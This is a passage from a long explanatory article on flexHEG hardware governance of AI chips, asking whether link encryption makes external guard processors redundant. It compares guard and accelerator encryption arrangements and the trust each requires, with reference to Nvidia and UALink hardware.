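# Whether link encryption makes external guard processors on AI chips redundant

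## What is an external guard processor, and why encrypt the links around it?

A guard processor is a small processor that watches or limits what an AI chip does under agreed rules. An external guard sits outside the AI chip's package, on the circuit board beside it, on the network card, or in the casing around them. Such guards are among several proposals for governing AI through the hardware it runs on. The proposal at the centre of this debate is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which four researchers set out in 2024 and 2025. Their designs pair the guard with encryption on the connections between AI chips, partly to stop the chip's owner from wiring around the guard.

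### Why a chip might have to prove or limit its work

AI chips are a convenient place to apply rules because training a frontier model takes a very large number of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated. Within one country, a regulator can rely on cloud companies to report what runs in their data centres. This doesn't work between rival states. Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that there may be no body that every side would trust with such a detailed view of its AI programme. Each state wants evidence that the other is keeping to a deal, but neither wants to reveal its training methods to get it.

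A device on the chip could do the checking locally and release only the conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes signed "receipts" for this. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to a trained model, their guards add up the receipts and publish only that the model took fewer than L operations, keeping the exact figures private. The party whose chips are subject to the rules is the prover, and the party that wants the evidence is the verifier. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* mentions a commercial use, in which data-centre companies could prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged the workloads they host.

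The same device could also block work that breaks a rule, such as a cap on the size of a cluster, meaning a group of chips that can work together at high speed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches one way to enforce such a cap. By default, each chip exchanges data with others too slowly for most jobs that do not fit on one chip. To set up a small cluster, the owner names the chips that should belong to it. The guards on those chips check that they all hold the same membership list and that the group's combined computing speed is under a threshold. The chips can then exchange data quickly within the group, but data still leaves the group slowly. The limit on outside traffic could be an average over several days, so that the owner can load a dataset quickly at the start of a job and copy off the results at the end. The threshold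 has to be low enough that nobody could usefully combine many small clusters over the slow connections. The paper advises caution in setting it, since better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability.

A licence that expires is another. The chip runs, or runs jobs above a certain scale, only while it holds a signed permission from some authority, which lapses unless renewed. Petrie and colleagues argue in their 2025 overview that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but blocking a renewal would only let the licence lapse. The licence file can arrive by any channel, so the scheme works for chips with no internet connection, but it needs a clock that the owner cannot tamper with. A counter of operating cycles could replace the clock, though an owner could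 then leave chips idle in secret and save up running time.

### What there is to watch

An AI chip is formally called an accelerator. The term covers a GPU (graphics processing unit), a TPU (Google's equivalent) or something similar, together with its attached memory. The computing happens on a die, which is a single piece of silicon. The package is the housing that holds the die and its closest memory.

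Data enters and leaves an AI chip by several routes of very different speeds. In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, the connection between the die and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) carries about 3 terabytes per second, according to Petrie and Aarne. NVLink, which joins neighbouring GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes per second. PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads towards the network card and the rest of the data centre, carries 128 gigabytes per second.

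An inspector would be interested in these links because a frontier training run is spread across many accelerators, and each one viewed alone appears to be doing standard matrix multiplication. To learn which chips belong to the same job, or how much computation has gone into a result, a guard needs some view of the data moving between them.

### The flexHEG proposal

The earliest outline, an August 2024 memo titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sets two conditions. It must not be technically feasible to bypass the check, even by physical tampering, and still have a usable chip. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without retooling the hardware. The interim report that contains the cluster cap, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, is dated 23 August 2024. Dalrymple came up with the original concept.

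Three longer reports, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, followed in April 2025. The four researchers wrote the overview together, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the volumes on engineering and on agreements between states. The volume on agreements, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers, among other things, how rival governments could come to trust the same device. The 2024 papers call the guard processor a "secure processor", and the 2025 ones call it a "guarantee processor".

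In the basic version, the guard is a general-purpose processor with an open-source design. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can access the data and instructions going in and out, as well as some of the accelerator's internal state. It can sign claims about what it has observed and, if the parties want enforcement, block operations.

A secure enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the guard processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody opened it, which is enough where inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop the misuse immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect a breach and trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guard processor so that nobody can trigger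 it remotely.

The guard's rules can be changed by updating its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. The guard accepts new firmware only if the designated parties have signed it. These can range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states, where any *k* out of *n* named governments must sign. Each update can also change the list of signatories and the number of signatures needed.

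An owner might ignore an unwelcome update, so the guard could block the accelerator unless it receives a new one at regular intervals. The reports suggest every three months. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) wanted an interval closer to ten minutes, so that new rules could serve as an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. Forced updates could subject owners to ever tighter rules, so the 2024 interim report proposes that the chip can always revert to a minimal rule set, perhaps only the cluster cap.

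Dalrymple originally envisioned a more autonomous device than the 2025 reports propose. It would apply multilateral rules entirely by itself and send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know where it was. The 2025 overview drops parts of this vision as probably infeasible, at least at first, because a chip cannot detect malicious intent and a technology with no record of real-world use cannot justify the near-total trust the vision requires. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect occasional physical inspections, and they treat a device that only proves compliance, and never blocks anything, as a serious alternative to one that enforces the rules.

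Much of this rests on ordinary chip security. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware, and the rest of the chip's security depends on it. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets the chip run only firmware signed by an approved party, usually the manufacturer. Attestation is a statement the chip signs about its identity and the firmware it is running. A remote verifier can check the signature against a list of genuine devices' public keys.

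### Going around the guard

If the guard sits on the network card and counts what passes through, the owner could send some harmless traffic past it and run the real job over another port, or replace the card with an ordinary one. If the guard only takes readings from the side, without the data having to pass through it, the owner could feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne raise this worry about one candidate location for a guard, a plug-in server-management module that is off the main data path. Somebody could also divert accelerators in the supply chain before anyone attaches a guard to them, which the interim report counts as a major potential drawback of putting the guard on a separate chip.

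All of these are versions of one problem. A guard on a link matters only if traffic cannot go around it.

A physical remedy is to make the guard the only way in or out and seal the whole assembly. The flexHEG reports call a guard component in that position, on the accelerator's main data path, an interlock. The cryptographic remedy is to encrypt the links so that any data bypassing the guard is useless to whoever receives it.

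### Two chips and a session key

Link encryption means encrypting and authenticating the data that an accelerator exchanges with other chips. Suppose two accelerators, North and South, are training a model together and need to exchange updates to it. The security hardware at North's end generates a random session key, a temporary secret for encrypting one period of traffic. It encrypts that key with South's public key, which anyone may know, and sends it to South. Only South's private key can recover the session key. Both ends can then use this shared key for symmetric encryption, which is fast enough for the bulk data.

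North then sends a packet of updates. The method that the flexHEG reports have in mind, AES-GCM, scrambles the contents and attaches a short tag computed from the data and the key. A header with the packet's number and destination can stay readable, because the tag covers the header as well. If somebody taps the cable and alters one digit, in the contents or in the header, the tag no longer matches and South discards the packet. A third accelerator on the same cable, without the session key, can neither read the updates nor forge a packet that South would accept. (AES-GCM has a trap for careless designers. Each encryption under a given key needs its own number, called a nonce, and reusing one even once could let an attacker infer secret key material.)

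Whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can work together, and Petrie and Aarne build a protocol on this. The owner first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guard then obtains the public keys of the devices on its list, either from a table stored locally or from an outside governance system that can approve or refuse the request. The session keys go out only after that. The protocol can enforce a cluster cap this way because a chip that is not on the approved list never gets a key. It uses one session key per sender, since AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. The drawback is that an attacker who compromises one device could read or fake traffic from every sender whose key that device holds.

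Encrypting at these speeds takes real hardware. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate is 75 simple operations per byte, tag included. For all of an H100's NVLink traffic that comes to

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second,

or about 3% of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations that the chip can perform each second. The same sum gives roughly 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for the traffic to memory. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. For a guard too weak to encrypt everything, the pair suggest authenticating a pseudo-random sample of the traffic.

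### Three arrangements

Designs differ in where the guard sits and in which component does the encrypting. Three arrangements cover the main possibilities.

In arrangement A, an external guard is sealed in an enclosure with the accelerator and does the encryption itself. Data travels unencrypted between the two, and everything that leaves the enclosure goes through the guard. This is close to the interlock design that Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, because it gives the verifier less need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals. They think a modified network card could serve as the guard on existing hardware, since a data-centre company can already replace that card with another maker's. NVLink traffic would not pass through a guard there, though, so the enclosure would have to contain all the accelerators that NVLink joins. A guard on the main data path must also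 handle traffic at the path's full speed.

In arrangement B, the accelerator encrypts its own links, and an external guard decides which chips may pair and supplies the session keys. The accelerator's own circuits do the encryption, so the bulk data need not pass through the guard. The flexHEG papers discuss this arrangement less than A, but they describe most of its parts. The H100 already has AES-GCM circuits for its PCIe traffic, as part of confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data while the chip processes it. By April 2025 Nvidia had suggested that its next generation, Blackwell, might encrypt NVLink as well. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues list as open questions how confidential computing and the guard could share such circuits, and how to "pair" a guard and an accelerator securely when they are separate parts. They also mention an accelerator that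 cannot operate without its particular guard.

Arrangement C puts the guard function inside the accelerator's die or package instead of on an external chip. The guard can be a block of circuitry on the die, a chiplet (a small separate die) next to it, or part of the high-bandwidth memory. Dalrymple said in his talk that the compliance processor "doesn't need to be on a separate die". He explained that the separate chip came from a plan to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia processor, and that a future accelerator could include the guard as an isolated region of its own silicon, much as Intel's chips include a management processor. The interim report, which he co-wrote, had preferred a separate chip partly because outsiders would find it easier to audit.

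In arrangement B, encryption prevents a bypass only if the accelerator itself refuses unencrypted links. A sceptic could argue that if we trust the accelerator to do that, we could also trust it to enforce the rules. Does the external guard then add anything beyond easier updates and a separate audit?

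## What must the accelerator do before link encryption can stop a bypass?

What the accelerator must do depends on which component does the encrypting. If the guard encrypts, the accelerator doesn't have to do anything, but the casing around both must be very hard to open. If the accelerator encrypts its own links, it must follow several rules that its owner may want it to break, and it must keep following them when no guard is present.

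### When the guard does the encrypting

In arrangement A, everything that leaves the sealed enclosure passes through the guard. Petrie and Aarne divide the key-exchange protocol outlined earlier into seven steps. Suppose the owner wants eight accelerators to work on one job, each sending data to all the others.

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which, identifying each by a unique ID. With eight devices, that makes 56 one-way connections.
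2. Each guard reads the declaration and lists the devices that it will send to, in this case the other seven.
3. Each guard obtains the public keys of those seven. It can ask an external governance system, which replies with the keys and an approval certificate and may set limits on bandwidth or time. Alternatively, it can read the keys from a table stored on the device.
4. Each guard generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuits on its outgoing side.
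5. Each guard encrypts its session key seven times, once with each recipient's public key, and sends out the results.
6. Each guard decrypts the seven session keys that it receives. It may also check that the senders have approval.
7. Each guard loads the session keys it has accepted into the decryption circuits on its incoming side.

The accelerator does not make, hold or approve any of these keys. The guards generate them, and each session key is held by the guard that made it and the seven guards that receive data from it. Approval depends on step 3. If step 3 uses a governance system, that system approves the cluster and learns its layout before the job starts. If it uses the local table, nobody outside learns of the cluster, and approval depends only on the rule in the guard's firmware, such as the cluster cap.

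Either way, somebody has to compile the list of genuine devices' public keys. If they secretly added a key whose private half was held on an ordinary computer, the guards could send that computer their session keys. Petrie and Aarne expect accelerator makers to supply the list in most cases, as Nvidia already does for customers who check attestations offline. For agreements between states, they suggest that each party monitoring the guards' manufacture publish its own list, so that third parties can compare them.

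Under the seven steps, anyone who knows a guard's public key can encrypt a session key to it and claim to be an approved sender. The approval check in step 6 is optional, and the steps don't include a signature by the sending guard. A working version would need that signature, or an accelerator with no guard could feed data into an approved cluster. For the related problem of forged traffic from a compromised device, Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent so far.

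Suppose the owner has rewritten the accelerator's firmware so that it tries to reach a ninth chip. Whatever the firmware does, the accelerator's data can leave only through the guard, which encrypts it with a key that the ninth chip doesn't have. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe the interlock as treating the accelerator as a black box. The guard can also stop the accelerator altogether without relying on it. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues mention blocking its outside communication or throttling its power.

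This applies only to rules about who exchanges data with whom. When a rule concerns what the accelerator computed, a guard that takes its operation count from the accelerator's counters depends on those counters being accurate. Petrie and Aarne suggest having the guard recompute a random sample of the results.

### What the enclosure has to do instead

Data travels unencrypted between the accelerator and the guard, so an attacker who reaches that wiring can read all of it. They could also remove the accelerator and use it without the guard, since an accelerator that takes no part in enforcing the rules works just as well without them. The enclosure has to prevent both attacks.

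It must also cover every port, including the server's management and debugging connections as well as NVLink and PCIe. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing, describes a small management processor on the motherboard with its own network interface, through which technicians can get full access to the machine. Another connection, JTAG, lets engineers debug a chip's electronics directly. In arrangement A, the designer has to route these connections through the guard or seal them off.

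If the guard is a modified network card, the enclosure may have to contain a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who defeats one large enclosure gets many accelerators, and that nobody can replace a failed accelerator without opening the enclosure. They suggest including spares so that the rack keeps working after a few failures. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for each of Nvidia's B200 chips. They judge that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today, although they cannot say at what cost per device.

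As a fallback, the accelerator should disable itself before an attacker can get it out. One way is to spread thousands or millions of the microscopic fuses mentioned earlier through the accelerator die, so that circuits such as the multipliers stop working once the fuses blow. However, only the accelerator's designer can add these fuses, so the verifier can no longer treat the accelerator entirely as a black box and must rely on its maker to have built this part correctly. A large capacitor that discharges into the chip and burns out its circuits would avoid this problem because it needs no change to the die.

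### When the accelerator does the encrypting

In arrangement B, the session keys must pass safely from the guard to the accelerator's own encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider a version in which programs running on a GPU encrypt its data, and note that this version would still need a safe way to transport keys.

The accelerator itself must refuse to exchange data without the guard's session keys. If the guard requires attestation before issuing a key, an accelerator running altered firmware will fail the check and receive none, but this only keeps it out of approved clusters. An owner could still build a secret cluster from accelerators that exchange data without the guard's keys.

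A link can't carry unencrypted data if the accelerator at either end rejects it. A secret cluster would therefore have to consist entirely of accelerators that never had a rule to reject unencrypted data, including older models, or on which the owner has disabled it. But one defective accelerator inside an approved cluster could also use its valid session keys to decrypt the cluster's traffic and pass it on to unregulated chips outside.

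The encrypted-only rule is therefore a set of requirements for the accelerator, and either fixed circuitry or firmware could enforce each one. Unlike fixed circuitry, firmware can change after manufacture, and on Nvidia's GPUs secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

**The accelerator must encrypt and authenticate everything it sends.** In Nvidia's chips, built-in circuits run AES-GCM, while the driver (the host computer's software for operating the GPU) and the GPU's firmware set up the keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's software replaces worn-out keys automatically and that users can change this policy.

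The rule fails without authentication, even when one owner has both ends of the cable. AES-GCM generates a long string of pseudo-random bits from the session key and flips each data bit where the string has a 1. If the owner programs North to send only zeros, the string appears on the cable. A device on the cable could then combine the string with data from an unapproved chip, and South would decrypt that data correctly. The authentication tag prevents this because it would not match the altered packet.

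**The accelerator must reject unencrypted data on every port.** A designer could enforce this in circuitry by leaving out the unencrypted path, or by having the factory blow a fuse that cuts it off, so that no firmware could restore it. If the path remains and firmware reads a setting to decide whether to block it, whoever signs the firmware could remove the rule.

Even if the accelerator encrypts both NVLink and PCIe, the owner could still send data out through the host computer at the far end of the PCIe connection. The host runs the owner's programs and has to be able to read the data, so the owner could forward it from there to any machine. On an H100, this route has about a seventh of NVLink's speed, which is still useful. Encryption can't close the route while the owner controls the host, so the accelerator would also have to limit the speed of its PCIe traffic, or a guard further along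 the path would have to do so, as in the cluster cap.

**The accelerator must accept session keys only from the guard.** Otherwise the owner's software can supply the keys, and the accelerators will encrypt their traffic to any partner the owner chooses. The accelerator must store the public key of the guard, or of an authority that certifies guards, and use it to check a signature on each session key. The stored key could sit in fuses, and the check would most naturally be firmware signed by the accelerator's maker. The check must also confirm that the message is new, or the owner could replay an old approval.

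The designer has to choose whether each accelerator accepts keys from only one guard or from any certified guard. If it accepts only one, an attacker who breaks that guard gains one accelerator, but a guard failure could leave an expensive chip unusable. Accepting any certified guard lets a technician swap a failed one, but an attacker who steals a single guard's private key could unlock every accelerator that accepts it.

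Another approach is to make the accelerator depend on something only the guard can supply, such as an encrypted copy of the accelerator's firmware. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar idea for enclosures, in which tampering would destroy the key that decrypts the firmware. They warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock all of their own devices, and that a single rogue employee of the maker could leak it.

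**The accelerator must keep these rules after a restart or a firmware change.** A restart wipes the session keys, so the accelerator has to start with its links closed and open them only when the guard supplies new keys. Secure boot has to prevent the owner from loading firmware that lacks this rule. Hardware provides part of this protection by preventing changes to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Secure boot is itself vulnerable to physical attacks, such as a brief voltage disturbance while the chip checks the firmware's signature.

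Old firmware carries a genuine signature from its maker, so it is as much of a problem as forged firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of undated technical notes, describes some of the boot sequence. A separate chip on the motherboard and start-up code in the GPU both check the firmware of one small on-die processor. That processor then checks the next processor's firmware, which comes with the driver. The owner's computer therefore delivers some of the GPU's firmware, and the owner could supply an old version from before the rule existed. Rollback protection has to block this by storing a version number in secure memory and rejecting anything older.

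None of this would stop Nvidia from signing an update without the rule, and secure boot would accept it. The flexHEG designs require several parties to sign changes to the guard's firmware. To protect the rule in arrangement B, the accelerator would need the same requirement for any of its own firmware that enforces the rule.

**The accelerator must keep its keys secret.** If the owner extracted an approved accelerator's private key, an ordinary computer could use it to decrypt the session keys sent to that accelerator and pose as a member of the cluster, even though all the real accelerators were following the rule. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that is fused into each GPU at the factory and is never visible to software, firmware or the host. The temporary keys sit in slots that the host's management software can't access,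 and a reset destroys them. Circuitry therefore provides most of the protection, but the firmware that negotiates session keys must not leak them. Neither may be enough against a well-equipped laboratory, and Nvidia explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing covers.

### What each arrangement has to trust

In the table, a part is trusted if its failure, or its maker's bad faith, could let the owner connect accelerators without the guard's approval.

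| Part | A: the guard encrypts | B: the accelerator encrypts and the guard supplies keys |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator logic | Not trusted, except for any self-disablement circuits on its die | Trusted to encrypt, reject unencrypted data, check where keys come from and keep them secret |
| Accelerator's firmware signer | Not trusted | Trusted for every rule that firmware enforces, since one signed update could remove it |
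| Guard | Trusted with the session keys and the data | Trusted with approvals, and with session keys if it generates them; the data need not pass through it |
| Enclosure | Trusted to keep the owner away from the unencrypted wiring and the bare accelerator | Trusted to protect the guard's keys; around the accelerator, it backs up the chip's own defences |
| Switches | Not trusted, unless they compute on the data | Not trusted, unless they compute on the data |

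The exception for switches comes up in practice because some switches add up data from many accelerators as it passes through, which saves the accelerators time. A switch can't add up encrypted numbers of this kind, so it needs the session keys. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would have to become flexHEG devices themselves, decrypting the data, doing the sums and encrypting the result.

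Of these, the firmware signer is the most awkward for rival states, because one side's chip maker may be the other side's adversary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into AI chips. The paper's alternative is a network tap, a separate device that both sides have vetted and that intercepts data travelling between chips.

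### What accelerators offer in 2026

Several makers now have most of the circuitry that arrangement B would need. But they built it for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. The customer chooses to encrypt and holds the keys at one end. In chip governance, that customer may be the party whose clusters the verifier wants to limit.

Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, can protect a group of eight GPUs for one customer, but the traffic between them over NVLink stays unencrypted. Nvidia therefore includes the four NVLink switches in the protected group and has attestation cover them as well as the GPUs. The switches need to be trusted only because the links have no encryption.

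Blackwell, the following generation, does encrypt NVLink in the equivalent mode, for up to eight GPUs assigned to one confidential virtual machine, a software partition whose memory the host cannot read. On the connection between the CPU and the GPU, the driver inside that virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a shared session key using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for authenticating devices. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which both sides contribute to the secret and neither sends it over the wire. One of the two parties, the driver, is software that the customer runs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this exchange but don't explain how the GPUs agree on the keys for NVLink.

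The encryption is optional. The setup instructions begin with enabling the secure mode, and Nvidia's benchmarks compare the same Blackwell system with confidential computing on and off. A development mode keeps the encryption but reopens the performance counters.

A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, shows that link encryption needs software support as well as hardware. Blackwell's NVLink already had encryption hardware, but a user who started a confidential machine with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear at all. A reply said support would arrive in a later release, and the user eventually confirmed that it worked with driver version 590. At face value, the missing links resemble the effect of an encrypted-only rule, which would disable any unencrypted link. But they were missing only in confidential mode, which the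 operator could leave off.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, covers far more chips. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia lists it as in full production. Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment (an isolated area that outsiders cannot read or alter) to cover a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink network, and SiliconANGLE (2026) similarly describes encrypted traffic between GPUs and CPUs. These descriptions don't specify who sets the keys or whether an operator can switch the encryption off, and they give no sign that anyone outside could make it compulsory. If Rubin follows Blackwell, confidential computing will still be optional.

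PCIe traffic can be encrypted in two ways. In the older method, software encrypts the data and leaves it in ordinary memory for the other side to pick up and decrypt. The newer method, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the link itself in hardware and avoids the extra copying. A companion protocol called TDISP lets the customer's confidential machine accept the GPU as part of its trusted environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the CPU, the GPU, and the firmware and driver must all support IDE and TDISP, and that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must let the encrypted traffic through.

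IDE is therefore one option among several on a Blackwell system, and the operator could also run the system without confidential computing. The white paper explains how the driver and GPU set up their SPDM session, but not which component then sets the IDE keys. It describes no procedure for an outside party to require IDE or supply the keys. Even with such a procedure, the CPU would still decrypt the data for the owner's software.

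Nvidia's competitors and several of its customers have developed UALink, an open standard for connecting up to 1,024 accelerators. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes its security feature, UALinkSec, which encrypts data all the way from one accelerator to the other, so the switch between them doesn't need the keys. UALinkSec is meant to protect against someone who has physically placed a device on the link, and in confidential computing also against the infrastructure provider and other customers on the same system.

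The customer's trusted execution environment configures UALinkSec. Kalyanasundharam writes that it provides confidentiality "when enabled", with integrity protection as a further option. *Securing UALink*, from Synopsys, which sells circuit designs for the standard, calls encryption mandatory and authentication optional. Synopsys may mean that encryption is mandatory once the security feature is in use. Kalyanasundharam co-chairs the consortium's technical task force, so his account carries more weight. Optional integrity protection would matter for a guard because, without it, an owner could use the trick with the zeros to feed in data from an unapproved chip if UALink's cipher works by flipping bits as AES-GCM does.

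UALink also lets the operator divide the switches so that accelerators in one group can't reach those in another. This resembles a cluster cap, except that the operator chooses the group sizes. Kalyanasundharam mentions no way for an outside party to set the groups or require encryption.

Attestation is the closest thing to an outside requirement. Before a confidential job receives a secret, such as a model's decryption key, Nvidia's remote service can check signed reports from the GPU and CPU against reference values, so a model developer can refuse to release its model to a machine that is not in the right mode. A verifier trying to cap somebody else's cluster usually has no such secret to withhold, because the owner already has the model, the code and the data. The verifier would need accelerators whose links stay closed until an approved key arrives. On existing chips, that means new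 firmware signed by the maker, and Petrie and Aarne expect firmware changes of this kind to need substantial help from the chip's designers.

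## Does that trust make the external processor redundant?

In arrangement B, the accelerator has to encrypt its traffic, refuse anything unencrypted, check where its keys come from, and keep doing so after a restart. A sceptic can turn these requirements into an argument against having an external guard at all:

1. Link encryption stops an owner from going around the guard only if the accelerators follow the encrypted-only rule.
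2. The accelerator itself has to enforce that rule.
3. The verifier must therefore trust the accelerator.
4. A verifier who trusts the accelerator that far could also trust it to apply the whole policy, including cluster caps, licences and limits on training.
5. So the external guard adds only easier updates and a separate audit.

No publication appears to make the whole argument, but its premises are in the literature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cap cluster size without a separate guard processor. Each AI chip has a secure cryptographic ID, and chips check each other's IDs before exchanging data. Each chip also limits how many others it will communicate with, and only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to that limit. If the limit falls, the chip cuts back its links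 or shuts them down. The paper also suggests encrypting everything that leaves the chip and using the supply of decryption keys to control how many chips can connect.

Research on accelerator security typically assumes that the accelerator itself can be trusted. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), which concerns chips for deep neural networks, assumes that the accelerator is secure and that everything outside it, including memory and the connections between chips, is not. This is reasonable when the owner wants to protect data from outsiders. In chip governance the owner may be the attacker, so the verifier needs evidence that the accelerator is secure.

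As for applying the whole policy, Petrie and Aarne consider processors on the AI chip especially promising places to run governance rules. They note that Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU. Some of these run a unit that communicates with the host's driver and reportedly has full access to everything in the GPU.

Petrie and colleagues come close to the sceptic's question in the interim report, which lists as open problems how far to trust the accelerator and whether to put the guard, the encryption circuits and the accelerator on one chip.

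### The argument does not reach arrangement A

In arrangement A, the guard does the encrypting. The verifier doesn't need to trust the accelerator to refuse anything, so it has no such trust to extend to the rest of the policy.

The sceptic could answer that a rule based on the accelerator's own operation counters again requires some trust in the accelerator, but the guard can recompute a sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like a guard with about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of its 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that divide the computation among them. Suppose the guard recomputes one result in 192 at random and the owner can't predict which. An owner who falsifies 100 results has about a 59% chance of escaping detection, but the chance falls to about 0.5% with 1,000 false results.

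This catches false results only for operations the owner has declared. To find undeclared work, the guard would need other evidence, such as power consumption, which Petrie and Aarne consider hard to falsify without physically modifying the hardware.

Arrangement A therefore escapes the argument, but it relies heavily on the enclosure.

### From one rule to a whole policy

In arrangement B, the first three steps are hard to avoid. A guard could try to control the accelerator another way, such as by cutting its power, but the owner could connect another power supply unless an enclosure prevented it. Pairing the accelerator with one particular guard doesn't avoid these steps either, because in the simplest version the accelerator would have to block itself from running alone, and the verifier would still be trusting it to enforce a rule.

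The argument's weak step is the fourth, which extends one rule to the whole policy. To enforce the encrypted-only rule, the accelerator discards any packet whose authentication tag doesn't match and rejects any session key whose signature is wrong. Neither check depends on what the owner is computing, and a designer can put much of the rule into fixed circuits. To enforce a policy on AI training, however, the guard has to interpret that computation.

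Even counting operations is complicated. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method for a model trained on many accelerators. Each guard starts with a new session ID and a count of zero. When its accelerator sends data, the guard attaches a log listing every accelerator that could have contributed to that data, with its operation count. The receiving guard merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each accelerator.

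A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose North performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to South, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If North adds this to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Keeping a separate entry for each contributor avoids this and takes only about 30 megabytes for a million contributors.

The owner can make the count too low in other ways, such as disguising the results of another training run as ordinary training data. The guards would then need an auditor to confirm where the data came from, or would have to delay any data whose origin is unexplained. In Petrie and Aarne's example, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

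If the accelerator streams its output, it can continue computing after the guard has sent the log, and the extra work can affect the rest of the output. The guard therefore has to add a margin to the logged count in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds it. If the designer overlooked this, the count would be wrong even though every signature and key was valid.

Rules about the type of work are even harder to enforce. A guard could try to recognise forbidden training from patterns in power use, memory and traffic, but it would sometimes flag permitted work. An owner who did not care about being detected could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet define many safety properties of frontier models precisely enough for a device to check them when its owner is trying to cheat.

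A verifier could therefore reasonably trust an accelerator to discard unauthenticated packets without trusting its firmware to count operations. Engineers could also test the packet check much more rigorously. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on its on-chip processors, which means proving mathematically that the code has certain properties. Formal verification is much harder for a policy engine, the firmware that applies the full set of rules, because the rules keep changing and some have no precise specification.

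A disadvantage of building a narrow rule into circuitry is that nobody can patch it. Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a permanent layer of firmware that would restrict all future rules, which they expect to be difficult to get perfectly right at the outset. The encrypted-only rule is far simpler, but a mistake in its circuits would last as long as the chip.

### The sceptic's reply

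A sceptic can accept that a built-in policy engine is more complicated than the narrow rule and still object that both depend on the chip's root of trust, secure boot and firmware signer. If an attacker defeats secure boot, or the maker signs a bad update, the accelerator can open its links to anyone, and even a flawless external guard can't stop it.

This reply is right about arrangement B. The external guard can't make the system more secure than the accelerator's root of trust, and an open, carefully audited guard doesn't make the accelerator's firmware easier to inspect. Fixed circuits reduce the problem somewhat, though the check on session keys would probably still run in firmware.

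But a built-in policy engine has the same weakness, and its own bugs can also make it fail while the root of trust is intact. An external guard avoids those bugs, but it may have its own, and the owner may attack the wiring between it and the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne expect signals that stay within the main chip to be much harder to modify, and they warn that a retrofitted guard may be easier to separate from its accelerator. The choice between the designs therefore depends on which of these extra risks is larger.

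A separate chip also has practical benefits that the sceptic's conclusion leaves out. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues note that it probably disrupts the accelerator's design less, and that designers could reuse it with different accelerators. These benefits matter for cost and timing, but they don't resolve the security objection.

### A simple model

A small calculation can make the comparison clearer. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not describe any real chip. A failure means that the owner manages to run forbidden work on a given chip at some point during its working life. The model uses four chances:

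- *a* is the chance that the chip's root of trust fails, including the secure boot and firmware signing that go with it.
- *e* is the chance that a built-in policy engine fails.
- *g* is the chance that the external guard fails.
- *b* is the chance that the exposed connection between the guard and the chip fails.

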